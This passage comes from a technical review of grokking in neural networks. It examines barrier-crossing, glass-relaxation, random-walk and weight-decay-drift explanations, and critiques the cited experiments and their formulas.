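At either solution, the loss relative to the unlearned state simplifies to $E(s)-E(0) = s\,(a/2 - s)$. The learned and unlearned states therefore have equal loss when $s = a/2$, which happens at

$$\gamma_* = \left(\frac a2\right)^{4/3}.$$

For $a = 0.8$, $\gamma_c$ is about 0.351 and $\gamma_*$ about 0.295. Between these values the learned state exists but is the worse of the two. Below 0.295 it is the better one, but a network that has not learned the feature still faces a barrier. The same formulas give the barrier at any $\gamma$:

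| $\gamma$ | Saddle $s$ | Barrier from the unlearned state | Loss of the learned state minus loss of the unlearned state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.00000003 | 0.00000001 | −0.32 |
| 0.03 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 | −0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.035 | 0.013 | −0.039 |
| 0.32 | 0.093 | 0.028 | +0.020 |

For small $\gamma$ the barrier is close to $\gamma^3/(2a^2)$, so it shrinks quickly as regularisation weakens. The saddle lies below $a/4$, so the barrier cannot exceed $a^2/16$, which is 0.04 for this feature.

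### The trapping experiments

Ersoy and Wiesner trained a three-layer linear network with 170 weights on a task with two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. As they varied $\gamma$, they found transitions at about 0.42 and 0.36, close to the calculated values of $\gamma_c$. They then deliberately put networks into trapped states. A network trained at $\gamma = 0.361$ loses only the weaker feature, a state they call rank 1. At $\gamma = 0.43$ it loses both, which is rank 0. They then lowered $\gamma$ and measured how long each network took to learn the missing features.

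The network that started at rank 1 took about 5,500 epochs, compared with 10 from random weights. The network that started at rank 0 took more than 7,000 epochs to learn its first feature and over 10,000 in total, with a long plateau in between. In the formulas, the stronger feature has the lower barrier, so the first step should have been shorter on average than the second. However, individual escape times vary so much that this one comparison is only weak evidence against the formulas.

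Another run used only 25 training examples to open a gap between training and test error. The network started at rank 1 with $\gamma = 0.0025$, and both errors stayed on a plateau for about 1,500 epochs, with the test error well above the training error. The test error then fell sharply and approached the training error, so this curve looks the most like grokking.

For the Arrhenius test, Ersoy and Wiesner started networks at rank 1 and measured the escape time at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, using 50 random seeds per learning rate and a batch size of 64. The logarithm of the mean time was close to linear in $B/\eta$, with $R^2 = 0.991$. They estimated a barrier of $0.15 \pm 0.05$ from the slope, but calculated one of about 0.003 from the loss.

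### Do the numbers fit a barrier?

The first difficulty is that the value of $\gamma$ for the trapping runs is 0.32 in the main text and the appendix, but 0.03 in the caption of the figure that shows them. At 0.32, rank 1 is the better state according to the formulas. A network that moved from rank 1 to rank 2 would therefore enter a metastable state, and the barrier to return would be only about 0.009. Ersoy and Wiesner call rank 2 the global minimum because 0.32 lies below $\gamma_c$, but the relevant threshold is $\gamma_*$, which their paper also defines. At 0.03, rank 2 is clearly better, but with $\eta = 0.08$, $B = 64$ and $c = 1$, the temperature is about 0.0006. This is thirty times the barrier, so thermal noise would carry the network over it almost at once.

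Ersoy and Wiesner also give the wrong saddle for $\gamma = 0.32$. They place it at $s = 0.41$, but no saddle can lie above $a/4 = 0.2$. Solving the equation puts the saddle at about $s = 0.093$ and gives a barrier of 0.028 instead of 0.003. This correction narrows the gap between the calculated and measured barriers from a factor of 50 to about 5, but the measured 0.15 is still almost four times the largest barrier that the formula allows at any $\gamma$.

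Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the gap to the other directions in weight space. In their account, the trap is narrow and the saddle broad in most of the 169 remaining directions, and this raises the effective barrier to

$$\Delta E_{\text{eff}} = \Delta E - \frac T2 \sum_j \ln\frac{h_j^{\text{saddle}}}{h_j^{\text{trap}}}.$$

But the wait depends on $\Delta E_{\text{eff}}/T$. Dividing the correction by $T$ leaves a constant, which shifts the line in the Arrhenius plot up or down without changing its slope. The correction also has the wrong sign, because in the multidimensional law they start from, as in Berglund's, a broad saddle makes escape faster.

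A miscalibrated temperature $T$ is a more likely cause, because converting the slope into a barrier requires the constant that links $T$ to $\eta/B$. Ersoy and Wiesner estimate this constant from the trace of the gradient covariance, a sum over all the weights, but do not give its value. For the wait at $\eta = 0.0005$ to be short enough to observe, the exponent can be at most about 15, so a barrier of 0.15 would require $T$ to be at least 0.01. By the one-weight formula, the gradient variance $c$ would then be about 2,600, which is very large for a task whose inputs have a variance of 1.

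The learning rates are also too far apart for one barrier to explain both the trapping run and the Arrhenius test. The trapping run used $\eta = 0.08$, while the test used rates 16 to 160 times lower, with the same stated $\gamma$, batch size and starting state. If the barrier was five times the temperature in the trapping run, so that the wait of 5,500 epochs was an activated escape, then at the lowest rate in the test it would be 800 times the temperature, and no network would ever get out. If the barrier was instead 15 times the temperature at that lowest rate, then at $\eta = 0.08$ it would be less than a tenth of the temperature, and something else must have trapped the network for 5,500 epochs.

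The straight line is weaker evidence than it appears from its $R^2$. If the network drifted without noise, the number of steps would be proportional to $1/\eta$. Plotting the logarithm of that number against $1/\eta$ at the same five learning rates gives a curve, but a straight line still fits it with $R^2 \approx 0.91$. The observed fit is better, but it uses only five points. Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate would distinguish the two explanations much more clearly, because batch size affects the temperature but not the drift speed. Ersoy and Wiesner kept the batch size at 64 throughout, so the predicted dependence on $B$ is untested.

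In the sparse run there may have been no noise at all. It combines a batch size of 64 with a training set of 25 examples, so every step may have used the full batch. The barrier at $\gamma = 0.0025$ is also close to zero. A small remnant of the missing feature could have produced the delay instead. If each layer starts with a weight $w$ in the missing direction, full-batch training gives

$$\dot w = (a - w^3)\,w^2 - \gamma w.$$

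For $w = 0.01$, the feature's strength is only one part in a million. At that run's learning rate of 0.1 and with $a=0.8$, the feature would take about 1,400 steps to reach the threshold that Ersoy and Wiesner use to detect an escape. That is close to the observed 1,500 epochs, if each epoch was one full-batch step. Measuring the missing feature at the start of the run would show whether this happened.

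### One-way jumps

SGD may also be unable to escape in the proposed direction. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, prove for networks of this kind that SGD can jump from a state of higher rank to one of lower rank, but has zero probability of jumping back, provided that the learning rate and weight decay are small enough. The proof covers matrix completion, which means filling in missing entries of a table. They expect the result about jumping back to hold for ordinary squared error too, the loss Ersoy and Wiesner used. Ersoy and Wiesner cite this paper but do not discuss the conflict.

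The single-feature model shows why. The strength $s$ is a product of three weights, so the gradient for each weight contains the product of the other two. When all three are zero, every training example gives them a gradient of zero, so they receive no noise, however strong the noise is in other directions. When they are close to zero, the noise is too weak to overcome weight decay, which pulls them back toward zero. Langevin noise has the same strength everywhere, so it would eventually push the network out of this region. Wang and Jacot therefore consider the Langevin approximation inadequate for these networks.

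The theorem requires a small learning rate but gives no explicit bound, so $\eta = 0.08$ might be too large for it to apply. However, the Arrhenius test used much smaller learning rates, which makes the reported escapes harder to explain by batch noise. Perhaps the checkpoints had not fully lost the weaker feature, so the networks never started at the bottom of the trap.

The jumps that Wang and Jacot do allow resemble grokking more closely in one respect. They trained networks on three of the four entries of a $2\times2$ table,

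$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & ? \\ 0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A rank-2 solution can fit the three known entries with almost any value for the missing one, as a memorising network might. A rank-1 solution has to fill in 4, the intended answer. Under SGD with a high learning rate and strong weight decay, a three-layer network jumped from rank 2 to rank 1 at around step 2,000. Wang and Jacot took copies of the network at various times and continued training them at gentler settings. Copies from before the jump fitted the known entries but got the fourth wrong, while copies from after it got all four right.

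Here a rare run of noise does produce generalisation. In the proof, the jump happens when SGD draws examples from the same column many times in a row, while weight decay erases what the network has learned about the other column. Wang and Jacot concede that the average wait for this jump "can easily be absurdly large". Their proof also assumes that SGD draws examples independently at each step. Most training instead shuffles the dataset and uses every example once per epoch, which limits how long such a run can last. Both the noisy settings and the sampling differ from those in a typical grokking experiment.

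### Traps and memorisation

Even if the Arrhenius fit is sound, the experiments would show only how a network leaves a trap that the experimenters put it in. This could explain ordinary grokking only if the same trap also holds the network after it has fitted its training data.

None of the trapped networks fitted its training data before it escaped. A linear network cannot memorise these noisy examples, and its training error also stays high while it lacks a feature. Ersoy and Wiesner accept this and argue that memorisation is unnecessary. In their ICML abstract, they describe the result as obtained "without invoking memorization or generalization as concepts". They suggest that in tasks with many features, a network could reduce its training error by learning some features while it remains stuck on others, and that this partial progress would look like memorisation. They add that the word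 grokking may cover several mechanisms.

That last point is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. A cascade of missing features would not obviously produce the pattern seen in modular addition, where accuracy is perfect on the training pairs and poor on the rest. Ersoy and Wiesner also point to nonlinear networks that go through similar transitions as $\gamma$ changes. These transitions make metastable states plausible in such networks, but they do not alone show that batch noise causes the escape from those states.

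The theory makes two testable predictions. Grokking should proceed in stages, with up to one stage per feature, and the delay before it should be longer in deeper networks. The second prediction follows from the landscape, where going from three layers to four raises the barrier from about 0.0008 to 0.013 for $a = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. Extra layers also slow the growth of small weights when there is no noise, so a longer delay in deeper networks would still need to be tested with different batch sizes.

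### An Arrhenius test on modular arithmetic

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, looked for an Arrhenius law in networks that do memorise. Of 500 networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 53, 168 grokked. For each of these, Lakkapragada estimated the free energy before and after grokking from the loss and the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, and compared the difference with the logarithm of the grokking delay. The points had a consistent negative slope, but a fitted line explained little of the variation.

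The same test on the toy model of superposition with the polygons was inconclusive. Across 60 networks, the fitted line sloped upward, unlike in the first experiment, but a cruder method of detecting transitions in the loss curve gave a downward slope.

Neither result directly tests barrier crossing, because Lakkapragada used the difference in free energy between the two end states, not the height of the barrier between them. When water freezes, a larger difference lowers the barrier and shortens the wait, whereas Lakkapragada hypothesized that a larger fall in free energy takes longer. Lakkapragada also defines the difference as the free energy before grokking minus the free energy after, but assumes that it is negative, which would mean that free energy rises when a network groks. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating the barrier itself as future work.

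## Slow relaxation without a barrier

A process can be slow even without a barrier. When a liquid cools fast enough, its molecules become unable to rearrange before they can form an ordered structure, and the liquid hardens into a disordered glass. The glass is not at equilibrium, so its structure keeps shifting towards a more stable one, and this relaxation can take far longer than the cooling did. The change is slight and continuous, unlike the freezing of supercooled water, which happens quickly once a rare event sets it off.

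Zhang and colleagues explain grokking by analogy with glass, with the training loss as the energy. Memorisation corresponds to fast cooling, because the optimiser lowers the training loss before the weights have reached the solutions that generalise. Grokking corresponds to the slow relaxation afterwards. They give no formula for the delay, whereas Ersoy and Wiesner predict how the escape time should vary with $B/\eta$. Zhang and colleagues' main evidence is a map of the possible solutions, on which they looked for a barrier and found none.

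### Measuring the volume of solutions

The map shows the Boltzmann entropy,

$$S(\ell, A) = \ln \Omega(\ell, A),$$

where $\Omega$ is the volume of weight space in which the logarithm of the training loss is close to $\ell$ and the test accuracy is close to $A$. Only differences in entropy matter. If one cell of the map has an entropy 10 higher than another, it holds about 22,000 times as much of the weight space. An entropy barrier is a region of small volume between two larger ones, like a narrow corridor between two rooms. Even if the loss is the same everywhere, a network that moves at random takes a long time to find the corridor.

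Wang–Landau sampling measures these volumes by pushing the network away from states it has already visited. Picking weights at random would not work, because almost no random network fits the training data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the basic procedure. The sampler keeps an estimate $g$ of each cell's volume, with all estimates equal at the start. At each step it proposes a small random change to the weights and accepts it with probability $\min(1, g_{\text{old}}/g_{\text{new}})$. It then multiplies the current cell's estimate by a factor $f$, which makes a return to that cell less likely. Once it has visited all the cells about equally often, it replaces $f$ with $\sqrt f$ and continues until $f$ is almost 1. If one cell has 100 times the volume of another, random changes lead into it 100 times as often, so the visits even out only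 when its estimate is 100 times as high.

Zhang and colleagues use a continuous version that treats the weights as particles moving with friction and random kicks. A force pushes them towards cells with lower estimated entropy. Calculating this force requires the gradient of the test accuracy. Because the accuracy changes in jumps, they replace it with a smooth approximation. Since the sampler uses the test answers, it can measure solutions but is not a fair way to train a network.

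### The map for modular arithmetic

The network was a one-layer transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues used, with about 215,000 weights. The three tasks were to compute $x+y$, $x^2+y$ and $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 67. Half of the 4,489 pairs $(x, y)$ were training data. With AdamW, the network grokked the first two tasks, with a longer delay on the second, and never learned the third. The sampler ran for 60 million, 80 million and 20 million steps on the three tasks, until the maps stopped changing noticeably.

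On the first two maps, AdamW training follows a roughly L-shaped path. The training loss falls while test accuracy stays low, and then accuracy rises at low loss. Zhang and colleagues found no dip in entropy along the path as accuracy rose. They also found that the equilibrium curve, which gives the test accuracy with the highest entropy at each training loss, is continuous. AdamW stayed far below this curve for most of the run. On the third task, even the equilibrium states failed to generalise, though some states reached about 20% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for guessing.

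With enough data, generalising solutions should take up most of the volume, even if they were rare at first, provided that the network can represent the rule. A network that has only memorised gets an unseen pair right about one time in 67, so each pair added to the training set rules out about 98.5% of the remaining volume of memorising solutions but almost none of the volume of generalising ones.

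The experiments of Pakman and colleagues only partly support this. They sampled image classifiers whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$ and compared typical networks that fit the training data with networks trained by gradient descent. With 30 handwritten digits as training data, one architecture reached 28.5% test accuracy under random sampling and 58.7% under full-batch training. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. More data narrowed the gap in most cases, but gradient training gave higher accuracy in every comparison. The advantage that Zhang and colleagues found for high-entropy states therefore does not hold for neural networks in general.

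### What the map can miss

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Rubin and colleagues were wrong to call grokking a first-order transition. However, the competing minima in Rubin and colleagues' theory belong to single neurons, so mapping the whole network's test accuracy does not show whether they exist. The two studies also used different networks, data and training methods, which Zhang and colleagues suggest is probably why their results conflict.

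The continuous equilibrium curve is also compatible with a first-order transition, because the map plots accuracy against energy, not temperature. As ice absorbs heat at its melting point, the fraction of water rises smoothly with energy, even though the equilibrium state jumps as a function of temperature. Similarly, the network's average output does not jump at the transition that Rubin and colleagues describe.

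A map with two coordinates can also hide a barrier in some other direction. Suppose a building's ground floor covers the west half and its upper floor the east half, with a small overlap in the middle where one narrow staircase joins them. A plan that shows only the total floor space at each point from west to east has no gap, but anyone who crosses the building has to find the staircase. Zhang and colleagues saw no barrier when they used test loss instead of test accuracy, but the two are too closely related for the switch to reveal a hidden direction. A sampler that never crosses a barrier can still produce a stable map, so a stable map does not guarantee that the sampler found every passage. In a later paper, *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim more narrowly that there are no "macroscopic" barriers.

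The volumes would be infinite without limits on the weights, so Zhang and colleagues confined each layer's weights to a range that ordinary training typically reaches. The results depend on these limits. Widening every range by 10% adds about 0.095 to the entropy for each weight that can vary freely. If a generalising solution leaves 10,000 more weights free than a memorising one, this change alone raises its entropy advantage by about 950. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* and report that moderate changes to the limits do not alter their results qualitatively, so the direction of the advantage is more reliable than its size.

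Weight decay causes a more basic mismatch between the map and the AdamW runs. On the map, all weights within the limits count equally if they give the same training loss, but the runs penalised large weights. Even with thermal noise, those runs would therefore not approach the map's equilibrium.

When Zhang and colleagues rescaled the weights after every step to keep their norm at 30, the delay almost disappeared and the AdamW path ran just below the equilibrium curve. They see this as the counterpart of slow cooling, in which the liquid stays at equilibrium and no glass forms. But fixing the norm also removed the severely memorising states from the map, which left less room for a gap between the AdamW path and the equilibrium curve. The same result would also be expected if large weights caused the delay.

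### An optimiser that seeks high entropy

Zhang and colleagues also built an optimiser, WanD, which applies Wang–Landau sampling to the training loss alone. It starts with a bias towards low loss values, pushes the network away from values it has already visited, and adds random kicks. On modular addition, the network generalised after about 2,000 steps, with almost no gap between training and test accuracy.

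AdamW needed about as many steps as WanD to generalise, so WanD must have closed the gap by fitting the training data later. This is consistent with the idea that slower cooling avoids the glass, but it does not show that a memorising network relaxes any faster. WanD also differs from AdamW in several ways at once. It has momentum and noise but no weight decay, and it follows the gradient of $\ln L$, which is $\nabla L/L$. At a loss of 0.0001, this is 10,000 times larger than the ordinary gradient, so the push towards lower loss does not fade as it usually does.

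On $x^2+y$, a blend of WanD and AdamW generalised in about a third of the steps that AdamW took. The blend sets each optimiser's share from the current test accuracy $A$, so training uses information about the test answers. Zhang and colleagues give WanD's share as $(2A-1)^2$, which starts near 1, falls to zero at 50% accuracy and rises again. However, they describe the opposite pattern, so the formula may give AdamW's share instead. They acknowledge that WanD is sensitive to its settings and unstable near generalisation.

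The weight norm under WanD grew to about 175, which refutes the claim that a network can generalise only if its weights are small. Weight decay may still matter in the AdamW runs, which may reach generalisation in a different way. Noise without decay would also be expected to increase the norm, because weight space has far more volume at large norms. For 215,000 weights, a thin shell of norm 175 has an entropy about 380,000 higher than one of norm 30 with the same relative thickness.

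### What moves the weights?

A glass relaxes because its molecules keep moving at random. Entropy has an effect because a system moving at random spends more time in larger regions, and this effect is absent when the path has no randomness. The AdamW runs of Zhang and colleagues used the full training set at every step, so they had no batch noise. The map may correctly show that generalising solutions have the most volume, but their volume would not explain why AdamW moves towards them.

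Zhang and colleagues attribute the slowness to small gradients at low training loss. This explanation is incomplete for AdamW, which adjusts its step sizes to compensate for small gradients. It also doesn't explain what determines the direction in which the weights move. An obvious candidate is weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights toward zero after the network has fitted its training data.

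Some glass-like slowing occurs without thermal motion over barriers. Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, compared neural networks with a standard model of a glass. After sudden cooling, the model slows down because it runs out of downhill directions. Networks trained with SGD showed a similar effect, called ageing, while the loss was falling, in which the longer a network had trained, the longer its weights took to move a given distance. Once the loss was close to zero, the ageing stopped and the weights diffused along the bottom of the landscape. Only networks too small to fit their data behaved like typical glasses throughout. These results fit poorly with the analogy between grokking and glasses, because a grokking network can fit its training data easily and its delay comes afterwards. However, the networks studied were ordinary image classifiers, which did not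 grok.

Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, looked for glassy behaviour in image classifiers trained with Langevin noise. They found ageing at low temperatures, but no temperature above zero at which the relaxation time grew without limit. They also found no caging, the temporary trapping of a molecule by its neighbours, and none of the two-step relaxation that caging produces in real glasses. Networks evidently share only some properties of glasses, so slow change alone is not enough to identify a glass.

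### A random walk among solutions

*How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2025) assumes the randomness and derives a delay from it. While a network is memorising, the gradient pushes it steadily, so it covers a distance proportional to the number of steps $t$. Once the training loss is zero, there is no gradient, and the network wanders randomly among the solutions, covering a distance proportional to $\sqrt t$. If the two distances are similar, the delay is the square of the memorisation time. This matches the most extreme example from Power and colleagues, in which memorisation took about $10^3$ steps and generalisation about $10^6$.

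The match depends on an unstated assumption about step sizes. If the steady steps have length $v$ and the random ones length $s$, equal distances require

$$t_{\text{grok}} = \left(\frac{v}{s}\right)^2 t_{\text{mem}}^2,$$

so the delay is the square of the memorisation time only if $v=s$. Random steps a tenth as long would make it 100 times longer. In the run from Nanda and colleagues, memorisation took about 1,400 steps, whose square is about two million, but the delay was less than 10,000. That run also had no batch noise, so the formula should not apply to it at all.

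Kozyrev explains why more data shortens the delay by adding a "barrier of entropy", so the explanation is not free of barriers. In this account, each new training example removes a fixed percentage of the region of memorising solutions, where the walk starts, but hardly changes the transition region, which makes the passage easier to find. The permutation task from Power and colleagues has 120 possible answers, so each new example should shrink the starting region, and with it the delay, about 120-fold. Power and colleagues observed that 144 extra examples, or 1% of the table, shortened the median time by only about 30%. The transition region must therefore shrink almost as fast as the starting region, and the theory does not predict the difference between the two rates.

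### Disturbing a memorising network

Chan and colleagues tracked how the weights moved during grokking on $x^2+y$ modulo 67, averaging over 20 runs with 70% of the data for training. They used full-batch training without dropout, so to let copies of a network drift apart, they added noise to the weights, too little to change the accuracy curves. The distance the weights moved in 20 steps fell about a hundredfold in the first 100 steps and kept falling until the end of training. When copies separated at the start, their similarity soon fell, held steady during memorisation, and fell again around the time of generalisation. Copies that separated after 100 or 1,000 steps remained nearly identical for much longer. Chan and colleagues interpret these results as two-step relaxation and ageing.

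Chan and colleagues also measured how winding the path was, using its fractal dimension, which is 1 for a straight path and 2 for a random walk. It fell to about 1 once the network had memorised, so during the delay the weights moved slowly in a nearly constant direction, and small disturbances did not divert them. This is strong evidence against a random walk in these runs. Chan and colleagues call the state "glass-like kinetic arrest", but one would also expect slow, straight and repeatable motion from a deterministic drift driven by weight decay. However, the measurement covers windows of only 20 steps, and the path could bend over longer periods.

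They then tried to speed up the process with a method from glass physics, where simulations swap particles of different sizes to reach equilibrium sooner. Whenever the fractal dimension of a layer's path fell below 1.1, their algorithm swapped random pairs of weights within that layer, moving about 2% of its weights. Adam with these swaps generalised after about 650 steps, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW. Adam with strong Gaussian noise also generalised sooner than Adam without it. Neither method needed weight decay, so random disturbance can replace it in moving a network from memorisation to generalisation.

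This does not favour relaxation over escape, because strong noise and swaps would also help a network cross a barrier. The algorithm rejected a swap only if the training loss rose above its value at the start of training, so it could accept swaps that destroyed most of what the network had memorised. A test of the glass account would need disturbances that keep the training loss low throughout.

### Do grokked networks reach equilibrium?

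In their account of glass relaxation, Zhang and colleagues say that a grokking network finally reaches equilibrium. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested whether perfect test accuracy is a sign that a network has reached equilibrium. They compared a network trained with AdamW on addition modulo 67 with one taken from the equilibrium curve by Wang–Landau sampling. Both had a weight norm of 30 and 100% test accuracy. They then trained each network on 500 extra examples while continuing to train it on the original data.

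| Extra examples | Original test accuracy afterwards, AdamW | Original test accuracy afterwards, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 75% | about 95% |
| $x^2+y$ modulo 37 | about 84% | above 98% |
| $x+y$ modulo 37 | about 97% | about 100% |

The two networks were clearly in different states, so a network can generalise perfectly without reaching equilibrium. This weakens the idea that relaxation to equilibrium ends the delay. However, the AdamW network in this comparison had not grokked in the usual sense, because fixing the norm at 30 removes most of the delay.

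*The Grokked Illusion* attributes the greater robustness to richer features, based on the effective rank of the weight matrices, which measures how many independent directions a matrix uses. For the matrix that produces the attention queries, which help determine which parts of the input the transformer uses, the effective rank was 2.2 in the AdamW network and 96.8 in the equilibrium one. But a $128\times128$ matrix of independent random numbers has an effective rank of about 103, so the high value may mean that the task barely constrains these weights and the sampler has left them close to random. Spare weights could still let the network learn new examples without disturbing the rule. The networks also differed in training loss, which was about 0.14 for AdamW and 0.37 for the equilibrium network. All ten repetitions of each test started from the same two networks.

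## Grokking without noise under full-batch gradient descent

Because full-batch training has no batch noise, a network that groks under it must leave its plateau for some other reason.

### The full-batch experiments

In the simplest such experiment, *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs, on tasks such as addition modulo 97. He used plain gradient descent on the squared error, without momentum, weight decay or other regularisation. Trained on 49% of the possible input pairs, the network first overfitted and later generalised abruptly. The training loss fell more or less steadily throughout, while the test loss rose to a peak just before generalisation began. The finished network used periodic weights, much like the solution that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer.

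Nanda and colleagues also used full batches, but with AdamW and strong weight decay. Their networks grokked with all five random seeds. The networks did not grok without some form of regularisation, and they took much longer with weaker weight decay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used full batches by default and measured grokking delays in runs of 400,000 to 800,000 steps, with three to five seeds per setting.

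| Full-batch runs | Optimiser | Loss | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov | Plain gradient descent | Squared error | None |
| Nanda and colleagues | AdamW, $\eta=0.001$ | Cross-entropy | 1 |
| *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, fully connected networks | Gradient descent with momentum 0.9, $\eta=0.01$ | Cross-entropy | 0.002 |
| *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, transformers | AdamW, $\eta=0.001$ | Cross-entropy | 1 |

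Grokking does not require batch noise, since it occurred in these runs without it. A drift towards smaller weights could explain grokking in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, where the sum of the squared weights fell smoothly while the network built its general solution, then sharply as the test loss dropped. But it cannot explain grokking in Gromov's network, where the weight norms began to grow when generalisation set in.

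It is harder to say how much batch noise changes the delay. Gromov also tried dropout and SGD with normalisation layers, and reports that regularisation and adaptive optimisers generally make grokking happen sooner and with less data. But these comparisons change other things besides the noise, so they don't isolate its effect.

A clean comparison would also have to time memorisation and generalisation separately. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, did this for transformers of different sizes on modular division. They timed memorisation on random labels, where there is no rule to find. Small networks generalised with no delay even when they had enough capacity to memorise the training set, because they learned the rule faster than they could memorise. A change in batch size could therefore shorten the delay between memorisation and generalisation just by slowing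 memorisation.

### Fast fitting, then slow drift

A network with only two weights can show how a delay arises without noise. Suppose the network has to fill in the table

$$\begin{pmatrix} u^2 & uv\\ uv & v^2\end{pmatrix},$$

in which every correct entry is 1. The training data contain only the two off-diagonal entries, so the training loss is $L=\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$. Any pair of weights with $uv=1$ fits the data perfectly, including $u=4$ and $v=0.25$, which gives 16 for the top-left entry. Only $u=v=1$, or the same pair with both signs reversed, gets the whole table right.

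Under gradient flow with weight decay, the weights follow

$$\dot u = (1-uv)\,v-\gamma u,\qquad \dot v=(1-uv)\,u-\gamma v.$$

Two combinations of the weights make the motion easy to follow. With $V=u^2+v^2$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}(uv) = (1-uv)\,V-2\gamma\, uv,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(u^2-v^2) = -2\gamma\,(u^2-v^2).$$

The product approaches 1 at a rate of about $V$, whatever the weight decay. The imbalance $u^2-v^2$ shrinks only because of weight decay, at the much slower rate $2\gamma$. Starting from $u=4$ and $v=0$ with $\gamma=0.001$, the equations give:

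| Time $t$ | Training entry $uv$ | Top-left test entry $u^2$ | Squared norm $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 6.05 | 6.22 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 2.56 | 2.95 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 2.02 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the network fits its training data in about 50 steps but takes about 200,000 to get the test entry nearly right. It crosses no barrier on the way, because the squared norm $u^2+1/u^2$ falls continuously along the curve $uv=1$ from $u=4$ to $u=1$, and weight decay can keep reducing it. More generally, gradient flow can never raise the penalised loss, so if it takes a network from memorisation to generalisation, its path crosses no barrier in that loss.

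Boursier and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for a wide class of losses in the limit of small $\gamma$. Over any fixed stretch of time, the weights follow nearly the same path as they would without weight decay, which ends on a connected set of minima. In an overparameterised network these typically have zero training loss. After a time of order $1/\gamma$, a second motion becomes visible. Measured in the slow time $s=\gamma t$, it follows

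$$\frac{dw}{ds} = -P(w)\,w,$$

where $P(w)$ keeps only the part of a movement that runs along the set of minima. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, the data gradient cancels whatever part of that pull would spoil the fit, and the remainder slides the network towards a smaller norm. Applied to the two-weight network, this equation gives the same decay of $u^2-v^2$.

The proof assumes a smooth loss and a training path that stays bounded without weight decay. It also assumes that the minima form a smooth surface and that the loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction that leaves the surface. The boundedness condition excludes classifiers that separate their training data perfectly under cross-entropy, because their weights would grow forever without decay. The theorem therefore does not cover the modular addition run of Nanda and colleagues, which also used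 AdamW. The time scale is still plausible for that run. With $\eta\gamma=0.001$, a weight subject only to decay shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 1,000 steps, and the delay was about eight times as long.

The theorem also does not cover test error, which improves only if solutions with smaller norms generalise better. Boursier and colleagues tested a case where such solutions should generalise better, training a network to recover a $20\times20$ table of rank 3 from half of its entries. They used gradient descent with $\gamma=0.001$. The training loss was close to zero by $t\approx1$, but the network's table had large contributions from many more than three patterns. From $t\approx100$, all but three of these began to fade, and by $t\approx10{,}000$ the network had recovered the true table.

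In Wang and Jacot's matrix completion experiments, a three-layer network reached the low-rank solution through a rare run of SGD noise, whereas Boursier and colleagues reached one without noise in a two-layer network. Depth may account for the difference. With two layers, the smallest squared weight norm that can produce a given matrix is proportional to the matrix's nuclear norm, a convex function that favours low rank. Extra layers make the penalty non-convex and can create traps like those Ziyin and Ueda describe. Even in the theory of Boursier and colleagues, the drift need only reach a point where the weight norm has no downhill direction along the surface, and that point can be a local minimum. A network stuck there would need noise or some other disturbance to escape.

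### How abrupt can a drift be?

The drift explains the delay in grokking better than its suddenness. In the two-weight network, the imbalance halves every 350 units of time from the start, so the test error falls continuously. This decrease looks late and sudden mainly on a logarithmic time axis, which papers on grokking commonly use.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove that a transition can be sharp without any noise. They study homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of it. Training starts from very large weights, of scale $\alpha$, with very small weight decay. The network fits its data almost at once with nearly fixed features and keeps that kind of solution for a long time. It then changes over to one shaped by weight decay, around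 the time

$$t_g = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\alpha.$$

The formula gives the time that weight decay alone would take to shrink the weights from size $\alpha$ to size 1. Weight decay shrinks them as $e^{-\gamma t}$, so this time is $\ln\alpha/\gamma$, or about 4,600 for $\alpha=100$ and $\gamma=0.001$. The transition is sharp relative to this time. In the limit of large $\alpha$ and small $\gamma$, the network still has the early solution even 0.1% before $t_g$ and already satisfies the conditions for the late one 0.1% after it.

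Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only large starting weights and small weight decay. Other influences, such as training's tendency to move to flatter solutions, could also cause a late change of solution, though perhaps a less sharp one. Lyu and colleagues describe their result as a proof that grokking occurs in several settings. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) disagree in *To Grok Grokking*, because the late solution is only guaranteed to satisfy first-order conditions, which do not ensure that it is the best one or that it generalises. They similarly object that the drift theorem does not prove that the early solution generalises badly or that the late one generalises well.

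*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) comes closer to the usual experiments by analysing Gromov's type of network on modular addition. It uses gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight to imitate the effect of Adam. According to Xu and colleagues, the analysis does not prove that gradient descent reaches the small-norm solution that generalises.

### Linear models that grok

Xu and colleagues close the gap for a simpler model, ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay). They prove that gradient descent overfits early, then generalises poorly for a period that can be made arbitrarily long by choosing a small enough $\gamma$, and eventually generalises well. The proof applies to any target the model can represent, given enough data and even more weights.

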